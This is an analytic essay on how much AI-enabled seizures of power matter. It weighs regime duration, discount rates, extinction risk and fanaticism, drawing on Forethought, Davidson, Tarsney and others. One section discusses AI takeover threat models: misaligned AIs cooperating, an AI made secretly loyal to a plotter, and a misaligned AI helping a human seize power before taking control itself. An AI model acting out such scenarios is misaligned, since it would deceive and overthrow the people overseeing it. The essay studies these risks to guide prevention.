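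The results also depend on how common bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's estimates range from one person in four to one in a million. If one person in four is a bodhisattva, a lone ruler has a 25% chance of being one, and ten powerholders would be nearly as good as a million.

A second model requires only weak altruism. Suppose every powerholder has a pet project and values some shared good, such as preventing suffering, a hundredth as much per unit spent. A lone ruler would spend everything on the pet project. But if 200 powerholders agree to give one unit each to the shared good, each gives up one unit of their own project and gets 200 × 0.01 = 2 units of value. The deal is worth making whenever there are more than 100 powerholders. If they value the shared good only a millionth as much, it takes more than a million powerholders.

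Disagreement could also improve people's values. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred, who could challenge one another as equals. Ten conspirators might not be enough, because people who seize power together usually have similar backgrounds and beliefs. All the models assume that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random from around the world.

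### When diversity and permanence cut the other way

Adding powerholders also raises the chance of including someone dangerous. If one person in 10,000 wanted to destroy everything and could do it alone, a group of a million would almost certainly include such a person. When Forethought adds these "destroyers" to its first model, using what it calls a wild guess about how common they are, extra powerholders stop being useful at about 10,000. Without destroyers, the best number in its models is between 10,000 and a million, and Forethought suspects that the real figure is higher. Diversity can also make conflict more likely and agreement harder to reach. These are good reasons not to give everyone the most dangerous technologies, but they fall far short of justifying a single ruler.

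Permanence could also be good, because the technology that could protect a dictator could also protect a democracy. American soldiers today are strongly committed to the constitution, but Davidson thinks some might support a coup if the government seemed corrupt and was failing. He suggests that AI soldiers could be more reliable, because their designers could make them refuse to help with a coup in a much wider range of circumstances. They might be loyal above all to a set of laws, or to the combined wishes of a very large group of people. If such a system protected people's rights and let them change their government, it would do more good the longer it lasted.

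The designers would have to leave room for society to change without letting anyone persuade the AI to help them take power. Wiblin imagines a rule requiring the system to accept any change that 90% of citizens want. That would stop a small faction from rewriting the constitution, but it could also protect old injustices. Slaveholders in the United States, for example, could have blocked abolition for as long as they and their supporters made up more than a tenth of the citizens. A permanent democracy might therefore preserve some of the same moral mistakes as a permanent dictatorship, but its citizens could at least argue about them openly and vote on everything else.

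### What would have happened otherwise

The argument so far assumes that society would stay free without a seizure. But suppose that if one group hadn't seized permanent power, another group just as bad would have done so a year later. The first group's seizure would then have deprived the world of only one year of freedom, even if its regime lasted 10,000 years.

Wiblin put a version of this worry to Davidson. If advanced AI will do whatever its operator wants, stopping one group from using it to take power may only leave the opportunity to the next group. Perhaps someone is bound to succeed, and the best we can do is help the right group.

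How much this matters depends on how long a free society would have lasted. In the earlier example, 5% of seizures lead to 10,000-year regimes. Suppose a free society has a constant yearly chance of falling under an equally bad regime that would last for the rest of the 10,000 years.

| Yearly chance that a free society falls permanently | Expected years of freedom that a 10,000-year regime takes away | Duration multiplier |
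|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 34 |
| 0.01% | 6,300 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.3 |

If free societies are fragile, most of a permanent regime's duration isn't an additional loss, because freedom would have ended anyway. This seriously weakens the duration argument, especially if we are pessimistic about preventing seizures of power. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is nearly inevitable should care much less about how long any particular dictator would last.

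The table assumes that the danger never passes, but Davidson expects it to be greatest when superhuman AI first appears. He argues that if developers make the most powerful systems refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, those systems also wouldn't help anyone build an obedient AI later, so the safeguards would reinforce themselves. Suppose a free society had a 40% chance of falling permanently during this early period and would otherwise be safe for good. A 10,000-year regime that began at the start of the period would then take away about 6,000 expected years of freedom, and the multiplier would still be 21. Even a large danger therefore weakens the argument much less, if it is temporary, than a small danger that never ends.

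The new regime could also be better than the one that would otherwise have taken power. If a mildly repressive group seized power shortly before a genocidal group would have, its rule would be an improvement, and the longer it lasted the better. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost anyone who wants power can name a rival who would be worse.

### If the alternative is an AI takeover

Some people think the worst rival for power would be a misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single AI developer would face less competitive pressure to neglect safety, which might make an AI takeover less likely. If one country held all the power, there would be no risk of war between great powers, and terrorists would find it harder to get dangerous technology. But regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same risks without a dictator. The struggle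 to become the sole power might also make everyone more reckless. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentrating power would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall.

A simple example shows how good a new regime would have to be for a power grab to do no harm in expectation. Give a free future a value of 100 and an AI takeover a value of 0, and assume that every outcome is permanent. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% if nobody seizes power and 10% if someone does. The expected value without a seizure is 80. For a seizure to match that, the new regime would have to be worth about 89, because there would still be a 10% chance of an AI takeover. If the risk without a seizure were 70% and a seizure still cut it to 10%, the regime would have to be worth only about 33.

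Seizing power to prevent an AI takeover therefore makes sense only if the risk is very high and the seizure would greatly reduce it, or if the new rulers would be nearly as good as a free society. People also disagree widely about the risk, and whoever has the highest estimate is the most likely to act on it, so even an honest and reluctant seizure could easily be a mistake.

The comparison also assumes that an AI takeover would be worse than rule by a human dictator. Davidson says this has been the usual view among people who think about superhuman AI. They expected an AI that took over to have completely alien values and do nothing worthwhile with the future, and many expected it to kill everyone. On this view, a human ruler, however selfish, would eventually run out of selfish uses for the universe and might do something good with the rest.

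Davidson thinks the question is more complicated, and sees some reasons to think a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover. His view of who seizes power suggests one, which is that a sadistic ruler could want people to suffer, while an AI with alien goals might not care about them at all. On the scale above, a sadistic ruler's regime would be worth less than zero, so lowering the risk of an AI takeover could never justify it. But most dictators aren't that sadistic, and if an AI takeover usually means extinction, a typical human dictator would probably be the lesser evil.

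In August 2025 Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups might come second to AI takeover in importance, although he thought extra work on coups would do more good because so few people were working on them. Importance depends on likelihood as well as harm, so this ranking doesn't show which outcome he thinks is worse. He also expects AI to be fairly easy to align, which makes human power grabs a larger share of the remaining danger.

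The two dangers could come about in different ways. A politician can win an election and then dismantle the checks on their power, but no country would let an AI run for president. On the other hand, misaligned AI systems might find it easier to work together. If one company fails to align its AI, others using similar methods have probably failed too, so their systems could cooperate in a takeover. But if someone makes one company's AI secretly loyal to them, there is no particular reason to expect another company's AI to share that loyalty, and that second AI might help stop the plot.

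The two dangers are also connected, because a leader can stage a coup with robot soldiers only if the robots obey. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that alignment researchers hope to achieve exactly this obedience. So when such a coup is most likely to work, a misaligned AI is less likely to be the alternative, and preventing a misaligned AI is a weaker excuse for seizing power.

A plotter could easily be wrong about whether an AI was obedient. A misaligned AI might help someone seize power because a human ally could take steps that the AI couldn't take alone, such as putting it in charge of the army. Seizing power to prevent an AI takeover could therefore lead to one. Davidson compares such an AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who helped local groups gain power over one another and then took control themselves.

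## How much of the harm remains after discounting?

The calculations so far give a death in a regime's nine-thousandth year the same weight as a death in its first. When governments compare costs and benefits at different dates, they usually apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage that sets how much less future harm counts than present harm. At 3%, a harm a year from now counts for 1/1.03, or about 97%, of the same harm today, and a harm a century from now counts for about 5%.

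Economists call the discounted total the present value, and changing only the discount rate can change it a lot. Britain has agreed to pay Mauritius for 99 years under a treaty over the Chagos Islands. When the Treasury cut its discount rate in 2026, an opposition MP asked how this affected the total cost. The written answer, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), was that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money, and that only the rate used to calculate their present value had changed. As a simplification, 99 equal annual payments of £101 million have a present value of about £2.8 billion at 3.5% and £3.2 billion at 3%, and add up to £10 billion without discounting.

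### The present value of a tyranny

Suppose a regime does harm h each year, has a yearly chance λ of losing power, and we discount at a rate ρ. If we count each year's harm at the end of the year, the first year's harm is worth h/(1+ρ) today. Each later year's harm is discounted further and multiplied by the chance that the regime survives that long, so the whole series adds up to

h/(1+ρ) + h(1−λ)/(1+ρ)² + h(1−λ)²/(1+ρ)³ + … = h/(ρ+λ)

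Discounting therefore has the same effect on the total as an additional yearly chance that the regime ends. For a permanent regime, λ is practically zero and the total is h/ρ. At 3%, a harm that never stops is equivalent to only about 33 years of undiscounted harm. If every successful seizure led to a permanent regime instead of an ordinary one, the duration multiplier would be

(h/ρ) ÷ (h/(ρ+λ)) = 1 + λ/ρ

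Ordinary regimes that last 15 years on average have a λ of about 6.7%. The middle column of the table compares a permanent regime with one of these ordinary regimes. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 5% of seizures lead to regimes that last 10,000 years on average.

| Discount rate | Harm of a permanent regime, relative to an ordinary one | Duration multiplier if 5% of seizures lead to 10,000-year regimes |
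|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 1.07 |
| 3% | 3.2 | 1.11 |
| 1.5% | 5.4 | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 68 | 4.0 |
| Zero | No finite limit | 34 |

At a 3% discount rate, the possibility of very long regimes raises expected harm by only 11%, which is much less than the likely error in any estimate of p. Without discounting, it raises expected harm 34-fold. Of the assumptions examined so far, the discount rate has the largest effect for a small change in its value.

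Discounting also shrinks the difference between long-lasting and permanent regimes. At 3%, a permanent regime does less than 6% more harm than one that lasts a century. If AI raised the average length of every seized regime from 15 years to 100, expected harm would rise 2.4-fold, compared with 3.2-fold if it made them all permanent. Someone who accepts a rate like this should worry about AI helping many dictators last for decades, and hardly at all about whether one of them could last for millennia.

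The date of the seizure doesn't affect these ratios. A seizure in 2056 does less discounted harm than one tomorrow, but the harm falls by the same proportion for ordinary and permanent regimes.

### The parts of a discount rate

Most economists explain discount rates with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the British philosopher and mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving it comes from:

ρ = δ + μg

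Here δ is pure time preference, the part of the rate that discounts later harm only because it is later. The other part, μg, accounts for people getting richer: g is the yearly growth in the average person's consumption, and μ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. With growth of 2% a year, people become twice as rich in 35 years, so an extra pound then does half as much good as it does now, which is the same result as discounting at 2% a year.

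HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the manual that British departments use to judge public spending. Until 2026 its main rate was 3.5%. The economists Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, explain how the parts added up:

0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The final 1% was an allowance for catastrophes. Only half a percentage point, a seventh of the rate, discounted later benefits simply for being later. More than half of the rate reflected the expectation that people would be richer in the future.

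### Does growing wealth make tyranny less harmful?

The wealth term makes sense for a tax that takes the same amount from people every year, because they miss the money less as they get richer. It makes much less sense for death, torture or the loss of political freedom, because a prisoner, for example, doesn't suffer less when the rest of the country gets richer.

The Treasury had already accepted a version of this point for health. At the time of the review, its Green Book discounted health benefits at 1.5% instead of 3.5% because it considered the wealth term irrelevant to them. Freeman and Groom recommended using the same rate for everything but raising the monetary value of health over time. If that value rises by 2% a year, the result is practically the same as discounting health at 1.5%, because the increase cancels the wealth term.

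A similar cancellation applies to some economic harm. If a regime costs people a fixed share of their income, the amount they lose grows as fast as their income. The table uses Freeman and Groom's recommended values for Britain (δ = 0.5%, μ = 1.25 and g = 1.5%), without their adjustments for risk.

| What the regime does every year | Effective discount rate | Harm of a permanent regime, relative to an ordinary one |
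|---|---|---|
| Takes a fixed sum from people who are getting richer | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| Takes a fixed share of a growing income | 0.9% | 8.6 |
| Takes a fixed sum from people whose income never grows | 0.5% | 14 |
| Kills a fixed number of people, or denies the same number a vote | 0.5% | 14 |

If the regime made its people 1% poorer every year, the effective discount rate on a fixed sum would be 0.5% − 1.25% = −0.75%. Theft of the same sum would then count for more each year, for as long as the decline continued.

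The harm could also grow over time because a free society would have kept improving. Suppose the regime holds incomes at their present level while a free society would have grown by 1.5% a year, and each doubling of income improves a life by the same amount. The gap in wellbeing then widens by an equal step every year. Each step is a new harm that lasts until the regime falls, so the ratio of 14.3 applies twice, once to the number of steps and once to how long each step lasts. A permanent regime would therefore do 14.3², or about 205, times as much of this harm as an ordinary one. If the free society would have stopped growing after 200 years, the ratio would still be about 130. Both ratios optimistically assume that people catch up as soon as an ordinary regime falls, and a slower recovery would reduce them.

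Over very long periods, the wealth term fails for a simpler reason. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply incomes by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth has to slow long before that, and once it stops, only pure time preference is left. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change* makes a related argument about climate policy, that over such long horizons discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations they are supposed to represent.

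### Is harm less important because it comes later?

Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Most moral philosophers who have considered the question agree that pure time preference should be zero. Mogensen acknowledges this in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* before arguing against them.

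The case for a zero rate of pure time preference is easiest to see with deaths. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit considered people who might die in a later century because radiation escaped from waste we left behind. They would lose as much as we would if it killed us. With a pure time preference of 5% a year, one death today would count the same as 39 billion deaths in 500 years. Even at 0.5%, it would count the same as 12.

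People often defend discounting by pointing to something that tends to increase with time. Parfit's *An attack on the social discount rate* (1981) considers several of these defences, including uncertainty and investment returns, and rejects them all. His general answer is that we should count such things directly, because they don't change at a steady rate.

This answer works well for power grabs. A regime may have fallen by its five-hundredth year, which is a good reason to expect less harm then, but λ already includes that chance, and adding it to the discount rate would count it twice. The investment argument is that £1 million invested at 3% would grow to about £7 billion in 300 years, so we might do better to save the money and let our descendants deal with the problem. That could work for a leaking reservoir, but an entrenched dictator could take the money.

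A better argument for discounting is based on special obligations. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps each generation may care more about its children than about people born a thousand years later. If our concern halved with each generation of 30 years, the discount rate would be about 2.3% a year.

Parfit had two objections to discounting for kinship. He argued that special ties don't justify discounting grave harms. A government may build schools only for its own citizens, but if its nuclear tests would kill people abroad, it can't count their deaths for less. He also argued that the discount should level off, because we owe something even to complete strangers. Mogensen argues that these objections can be answered. He admits that the approach has other apparent limitations, but thinks they largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole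 global community, because the next generation is then everyone's children.

Mogensen's argument is therefore more relevant to a world dictatorship than to a coup in one country. It also matters whether we cause the harm or fail to prevent it. A voter who declines to pay for safeguards against a coup withholds help from future people, which special ties might excuse. A company that supplies an army with AI systems loyal only to the president is more like the government with the nuclear tests, because it would be helping to cause the harm.

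If the discount levels off, permanence matters a great deal even to people who favour their own children. Suppose the weight we give to future people starts at 100% and falls towards a floor of 10%, closing 5% of the remaining gap each year. The duration multiplier in the main example would then be about 6.5, compared with 1.07 for a 5% annual discount that never levels off.

Another argument for discounting is democratic. If most voters care more about the present than the future, perhaps a government should respect that. According to Healthcare Economist, Cowen and Parfit replied in 1992 that the people who lose out from discounting are in future generations and can't vote. The democratic argument also doesn't help a voter decide how much to care about the future. At most, it limits what an official may do once the voters have decided.

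The most practical objection to a zero discount rate is that it could require enormous sacrifices. Suppose safeguards would reduce the chance of a 10,000-year regime from 0.1% to 0.09%. That prevents one expected year of the regime. Without discounting, people alive today should therefore be willing to accept up to a year of equally bad treatment in exchange. For a regime that lasted forever, there would be no limit to what they should accept. In a paper that Southan (2022) summarises, Mogensen argues that utilitarianism (the view that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing) seems to put improving the long-term future ahead of any duty to help people who are badly off now.

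Parfit thought this objection was a reason for limiting how much any generation has to give up, not for pretending that later suffering matters less. His logic seems right to me, since a fixed limit would protect us however long the future turned out to be, without treating distant people as nearly worthless, which a discount rate has to do to protect us.

 

The special-obligation argument is still a fair reason for a government to spend less on distant generations than on its own citizens, but it doesn't show that the thousandth year of a tyranny is less bad than the first for the people living through it.

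### The rates that economists and governments use

The best-known dispute over discounting concerned climate change. In his 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of about 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus used about 5.5%. They disagreed partly about whether to choose the rate on ethical grounds, as Stern did, or to match the returns people accept in markets, as Nordhaus did. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the arguments on both sides.

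At Stern's discount rate, a permanent regime does 5.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and at Nordhaus's it does 2.2 times as much. The ratios are much higher for deaths and lost liberty, which are discounted only for pure time preference. Stern set that at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance that humanity doesn't survive, which gives a ratio of 68. Nordhaus set it at 1.5%, which gives a ratio of 5.4.

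Most experts prefer a rate between the two overall rates. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked more than 200 of them what long-term rate governments should use. The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. An earlier version of the paper gives a mean of 2.27% and a range from zero to 10%. At 2%, a permanent regime does 4.3 times as much harm as an ordinary one. But the experts were recommending a rate for public projects in general, so their agreement is weak evidence about how to discount a loss of freedom that lasts for millennia.

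Britain cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in October 2026. The cut raises the ratio for a permanent regime only from 2.9 to 3.2.

The United States has gone back to higher discount rates. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the Biden administration had replaced the old rates for judging regulations, 7% and 3%, with a single rate of 2%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that this rate would have fallen gradually to 1.1% for effects in the distant future. The Trump administration restored the old rates in February 2025. Two months later, budget director Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 guidance on public spending, which uses a standard rate of 7%.

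At a 7% discount rate, the discounted harm of a permanent dictatorship is slightly less than twice that of one lasting 15 years on average. This is hard to believe as a judgement about tyranny. The 7% is an estimate of the return on private investment, which is useful for deciding whether a new bridge is worth more than other uses of the money, and nobody intended it as a way to compare dictatorships.

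### When we aren't sure which rate is right

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A harm in 100 years then counts for 37% of its full value at the lower rate and 0.8% at the higher one. The average is about 19%, which is what a constant rate of 1.7% would give. For a harm in 500 years, the equivalent rate is 1.1%. The higher rate makes distant harm count for almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the lower rate. Similarly, durable regimes account for most of the average duration because short-lived ones add little to it.

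In 2001 Weitzman used the opinions of more than 2,000 economists to propose a schedule of discount rates that started at 4%, fell in steps to 1%, and reached zero after 300 years. Harm in any year after that would count for about 1.8% of its full value. On this schedule, a regime that lasted exactly 10,000 years would do about 22 times as much discounted harm as an ordinary one, and almost four-fifths of that harm would come after the first 300 years.

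Freeman and Groom also support declining rates but found a much smaller decline. Using data on British consumption from 1830 to 2025, they estimated that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a century and hardly at all after that. Their evidence is about economic growth, so it is a good guide to the wealth term but has little bearing on pure time preference.

Their review comes closest to power grabs when it discusses "social insurance", meaning projects that help most when society is in deep trouble, such as preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects they recommended a discount rate of 1.5%, falling to 1% after 30 years and 0.75% after 75. Safeguards against a dictatorship that would impoverish a country seem to fit this description. If the 0.75% rate continued forever, a permanent regime would do about eight times as much discounted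 harm as an ordinary one.

But Freeman and Groom thought governments should stop relying on standard rates beyond 125 years, because small errors in the rate then have such large effects, and should analyse people's welfare explicitly instead. For irreversible changes such as extinction or lock-in, they recommended "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping choices open. Under an entrenched regime, people lose a free society's option to wait, learn more and then act on what they learn. Official discount rates give no clear answer about permanent regimes, because even the people who design them wouldn't use them for that purpose.

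Weitzman's reasoning is also harder to apply to moral disagreement than to uncertain growth. Someone who was 90% confident in a discount rate of 3% and gave a 10% chance to 0.1% would conclude that a permanent regime did 12 times as much harm as an ordinary one. More than three-quarters of the permanent regime's total would come from the rate they thought unlikely. If they gave even a tiny chance to a rate of zero, that total would have no limit.

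### If only people now alive count

Some people think we have duties to people who exist, but none to people who might exist later. On this view, a regime's harm shrinks as the people who were alive at the seizure die, and it reaches zero when the last of them does.

We can estimate the effect with the same formula, using the yearly chance of death in place of the discount rate. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, that chance is about 2.5%, and a permanent regime does 3.7 times as much harm as an ordinary one. With a realistic mix of ages, the figure is closer to 3.3. So this view weakens the duration argument about as much as a 3% discount rate does. Unlike a discount rate, it fully counts harm to anyone alive at the seizure of power, even decades later, and ignores harm to anyone born afterward.

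That is hard to accept if the regime tortures the sister. Who counts under the view also changes oddly with time. In 2076 we would give full weight to everyone then alive, including people we would ignore today, so we could predict that we would come to regret following the view.

A related view counts only people who would exist whatever we did. Parfit pointed out that large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a country under a dictatorship would have an entirely different population than it would have had if free. Someone born in the regime's third century would never have been born without it, so they couldn't complain that freedom would have been better for them. On this view, the regime harms them only if their life is worse than not existing. Parfit took this as a reason to doubt that an outcome is bad only if it is worse for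 some particular person.

Much longer lives could make the present-people view resemble a very low discount rate. If medicine cured ageing and everyone had a healthy young adult's risk of death, about 0.1% a year, people now alive would live another thousand years on average. A permanent regime would then do them 68 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

This assumes that the regime shares the cure. If it kept the cure from its subjects while a free society would have given it to everyone, each person who died under the regime would lose many centuries of life. In a country of 50 million people, a permanent regime would take about 48 billion years of life from those alive at the start. An ordinary regime would do this harm too, because about 27% of those people would die before it fell. The permanent regime would therefore do only 3.7 times as much, the same ratio as with lives of ordinary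 length.

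## Can a small chance of an enormous duration carry the argument?

In the main example, only one seizure in twenty leads to a 10,000-year regime, yet those regimes account for 97% of the expected harm. Someone who discounts future harm at 3% a year can nearly ignore them. For anyone who discounts little or not at all, the result depends on whether a regime could last that long and whether it makes sense to act on a small chance that one would.

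### A regime can't outlast its subjects

A dictator who had defeated every rival could still lose everyone he ruled to an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, and his regime could do no harm after that. A yearly risk that civilisation collapses therefore limits how long a regime lasts, just as a yearly risk of revolution does. The table assumes, as before, that 5% of seizures lead to regimes that only such a collapse can end.

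| Yearly risk that civilisation collapses | Average length of an otherwise permanent regime | Duration multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1.3 |
| 0.22% (20% a century) | 450 years | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 4.3 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 34 |

The chance that no one is left to suffer grows over time, which lowers the expected amount of later suffering. The arithmetic is the same as for a discount rate, but it doesn't require believing that later suffering matters less.

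The philosopher David Thorstad uses this arithmetic in *High risk, low reward* to argue that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason than they suppose to reduce that danger. Preventing extinction this century achieves little if it will probably happen soon afterwards. In the paper's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. The expected future is then worth four more centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

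The same reasoning applies to permanent dictatorship. People who worry about it often think extinction is quite likely too, which shortens the time they should expect such a regime to last. Thorstad cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that civilisation collapses by then. If Rees's risk continued in later centuries, an otherwise permanent regime would last about 145 years on average, and the multiplier would be 1.4.

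We can't use Ord's figure in the table without adjusting it. His definition of existential catastrophe includes unrecoverable dystopias, so part of his one in six is the chance of the regimes we are trying to measure. A collapse might also be temporary, and a regime with good bunkers might be the first to recover.

### Could the danger pass?

The table assumes the risk never changes. Many people who are pessimistic about this century think that we are living through a "time of perils", a phrase associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, and that the risk will fall sharply if we survive it.

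The multiplier depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Suppose civilisation's yearly risk of collapse is 0.2% at first and later falls to 0.01%. If the risk falls after 200 years, civilisation has a 67% chance of surviving until then, an otherwise permanent regime would last nearly 6,900 years on average, and the multiplier would be about 24. If the risk falls only after 2,000 years, the chance of surviving until then is less than 2%, the average is about 670 years, and the multiplier is 3.2.

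Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall soon enough or far enough. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Settlement would do much less, at least for a long time, against a hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel between planets. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

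These are good reasons not to assume that a free world will become safe by itself, but weaker reasons to think that an entrenched dictatorship would remain in danger. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage its risks. Leaving this out to keep a paper short is reasonable for most purposes, but the possibility is central here because a world dictatorship would be such an authority.

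The report on lock-in by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explains how a regime might last for an enormously long time. Natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years, but a prepared regime could run its machines on non-solar energy. Its surveillance could also stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction. Forethought concludes that the main limits on a dominant institution would then be alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical events that disrupted the whole universe.

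A dictator who ruled one country among many would have much less protection. He could watch his own laboratories, but not those of his rivals, and he might still be drawn into a nuclear war. It also matters whether the human subjects survive, because an AI government that outlived them all would be very durable but would no longer be oppressing them.

If a regime really did make civilisation safer, that would also help the dictator's case, because many of the regime's years would be years that a free society would never have reached. Suppose civilisation would last 1,000 years on average if it stayed free and 10,000 under the regime. The regime then takes away 1,000 years of freedom and adds 9,000 years that would not otherwise have happened. If we count extra lives as a benefit, the regime is better overall as long as a year of life under it is worth more than a tenth of a year of free life.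 If we don't count them, the loss is still only 1,000 years. The full 10,000 years count as harm only if life under the regime is worse than no life.

So a dominant regime can last longer than the risk of extinction would otherwise allow, but this may add much less harm than its duration suggests. The case for a very large multiplier is strongest if a free society would also have become safe from extinction.

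### Do the effects of a seizure wash out?

Even if civilisation survives, later events could cancel the difference that a seizure of power makes. The regime might fall, or the free society it replaced might have fallen anyway. People who doubt that we can predictably improve the distant future often say that the effects of our actions "wash out".

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a model of this objection. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. In the model, we try to put the world into a better state, and each year there is a chance r that some later event makes our effort irrelevant, either by undoing it or by bringing about the better state without us. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If a year in the better state is always worth the same amount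 v more than a year in the worse one, and our effort raises the chance of getting the better state by d, then over a long enough future

expected benefit ≈ d × v / r

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other option is preventing human extinction, where Tarsney deliberately assumes a tiny effect, with the money raising the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. The model includes only benefits after those thousand years.

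If humanity settles the galaxy, so that more lives are at stake as time passes, preventing extinction does more good as long as r is below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about one in 80 million. But this second threshold rises by a factor of about 500,000, to 0.6%, with a less cautious estimate of what the money achieves and a hundred times as much value on Earth each year. Nobody can measure either of these inputs well.

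The duration argument is easier to support than Tarsney's example because it compares only how long the effects of equally likely seizures last. It doesn't depend on whether a particular million dollars changes anything. In the main example, the multiplier exceeds 2 once the long regimes' effects last more than about 315 years on average, which means a yearly chance of cancellation below about 0.3%.

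That is still demanding, because several things could cancel the effect and their probabilities add up. Suppose that each year an entrenched regime has a 0.05% chance of falling, the free society it replaced would have had a 0.05% chance of falling to something just as bad, and civilisation has a 0.1% chance of collapsing. Together these come to 0.2% a year, so the harm lasts 500 years on average and the multiplier is about 2.6.

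Tarsney suspects that the effects of changing institutions fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction. Later generations can repeal a reform, or pass it themselves if we fail to, but extinction is harder to reverse. Tarsney also finds few examples of people correctly predicting the effects of their actions centuries ahead, apart perhaps from the founders of some family fortunes and dynasties.

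MacAskill wrote his Forethought essay on path-dependence largely to answer this objection. He agrees that history has been in constant flux but denies that it must stay that way. It could be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. Much of the flux so far has come from deaths, inventions and rivals, and advanced AI could help a regime control all three. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover. That number is a personal judgement, and he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen.

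He also questions whether extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then partly be a choice about who lives in this part of the universe, and we would need a view about whose civilisation would be better. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run already has such a view.

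Tarsney's doubts are mostly about things later governments can change, such as a constitution or a tax law, while MacAskill's answer is about entrenched regimes, whose effects last by definition. The 5% in the main example is already the chance of successful entrenchment, so MacAskill's mechanisms are reasons to think the 5% isn't zero, but they can't be counted again as reasons to multiply it by a larger number. They also don't show that a free society would have stayed free.

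We are therefore left unsure what r is, and the average depends mostly on the most hopeful possibility for the dictator. Suppose we are 90% confident that the effects of an entrenched regime wash out at 1% a year, and give a 10% chance to 0.01%. The expected duration of the effects is then

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 years

We give an enormous duration only a 10% chance if a regime becomes entrenched, but that possibility accounts for 92% of the total expected harm. With a 2% chance of a seizure and a 5% chance that it leads to entrenchment, the chance of all three is one in 10,000.

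### Acting on tiny chances

People do insure against one in 10,000 chances, but multiplying probability by duration works the same way for any chance, however small. A one in a billion chance of a regime that lasts a trillion years would add 1,000 expected years of tyranny, a hundred times as many as all the 10,000-year regimes in the main example. Everyone's priorities would then depend on the longest-lasting tyranny that anyone could imagine.

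Philosophers call the willingness to accept such calculations even when the probability is tiny "fanaticism". *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any modest benefit and any tiny probability, some benefit is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest one for certain. For example, a fanatic would spend $2,000 on research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future, rather than give it to a charity that would certainly save one person from malaria.

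Wilkinson accepts that this looks absurd, but argues that the alternatives are worse. Saving ten billion lives with a one in a million chance of failure seems better than saving one life for certain. Accepting the same proportional drop in the chance of success again, in return for vastly more lives, seems better still. After about 21 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject one of the trades, although each seemed to be an improvement, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

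Wilkinson also thinks our intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1% chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

The usual ways to avoid fanaticism affect the duration argument very differently.

One response is to put a bound on value, so that harm beyond a certain amount adds nothing. Suppose the harm of tyranny counts fully for the first 1,000 years and not at all after that. A 10,000-year regime then counts as 1,000 years, and the multiplier falls from 34 to 4.3. If the bound were 100 years, the multiplier would be 1.3. A bound also makes the trillion-year regime negligible, since it would add only a millionth of a year of expected harm.

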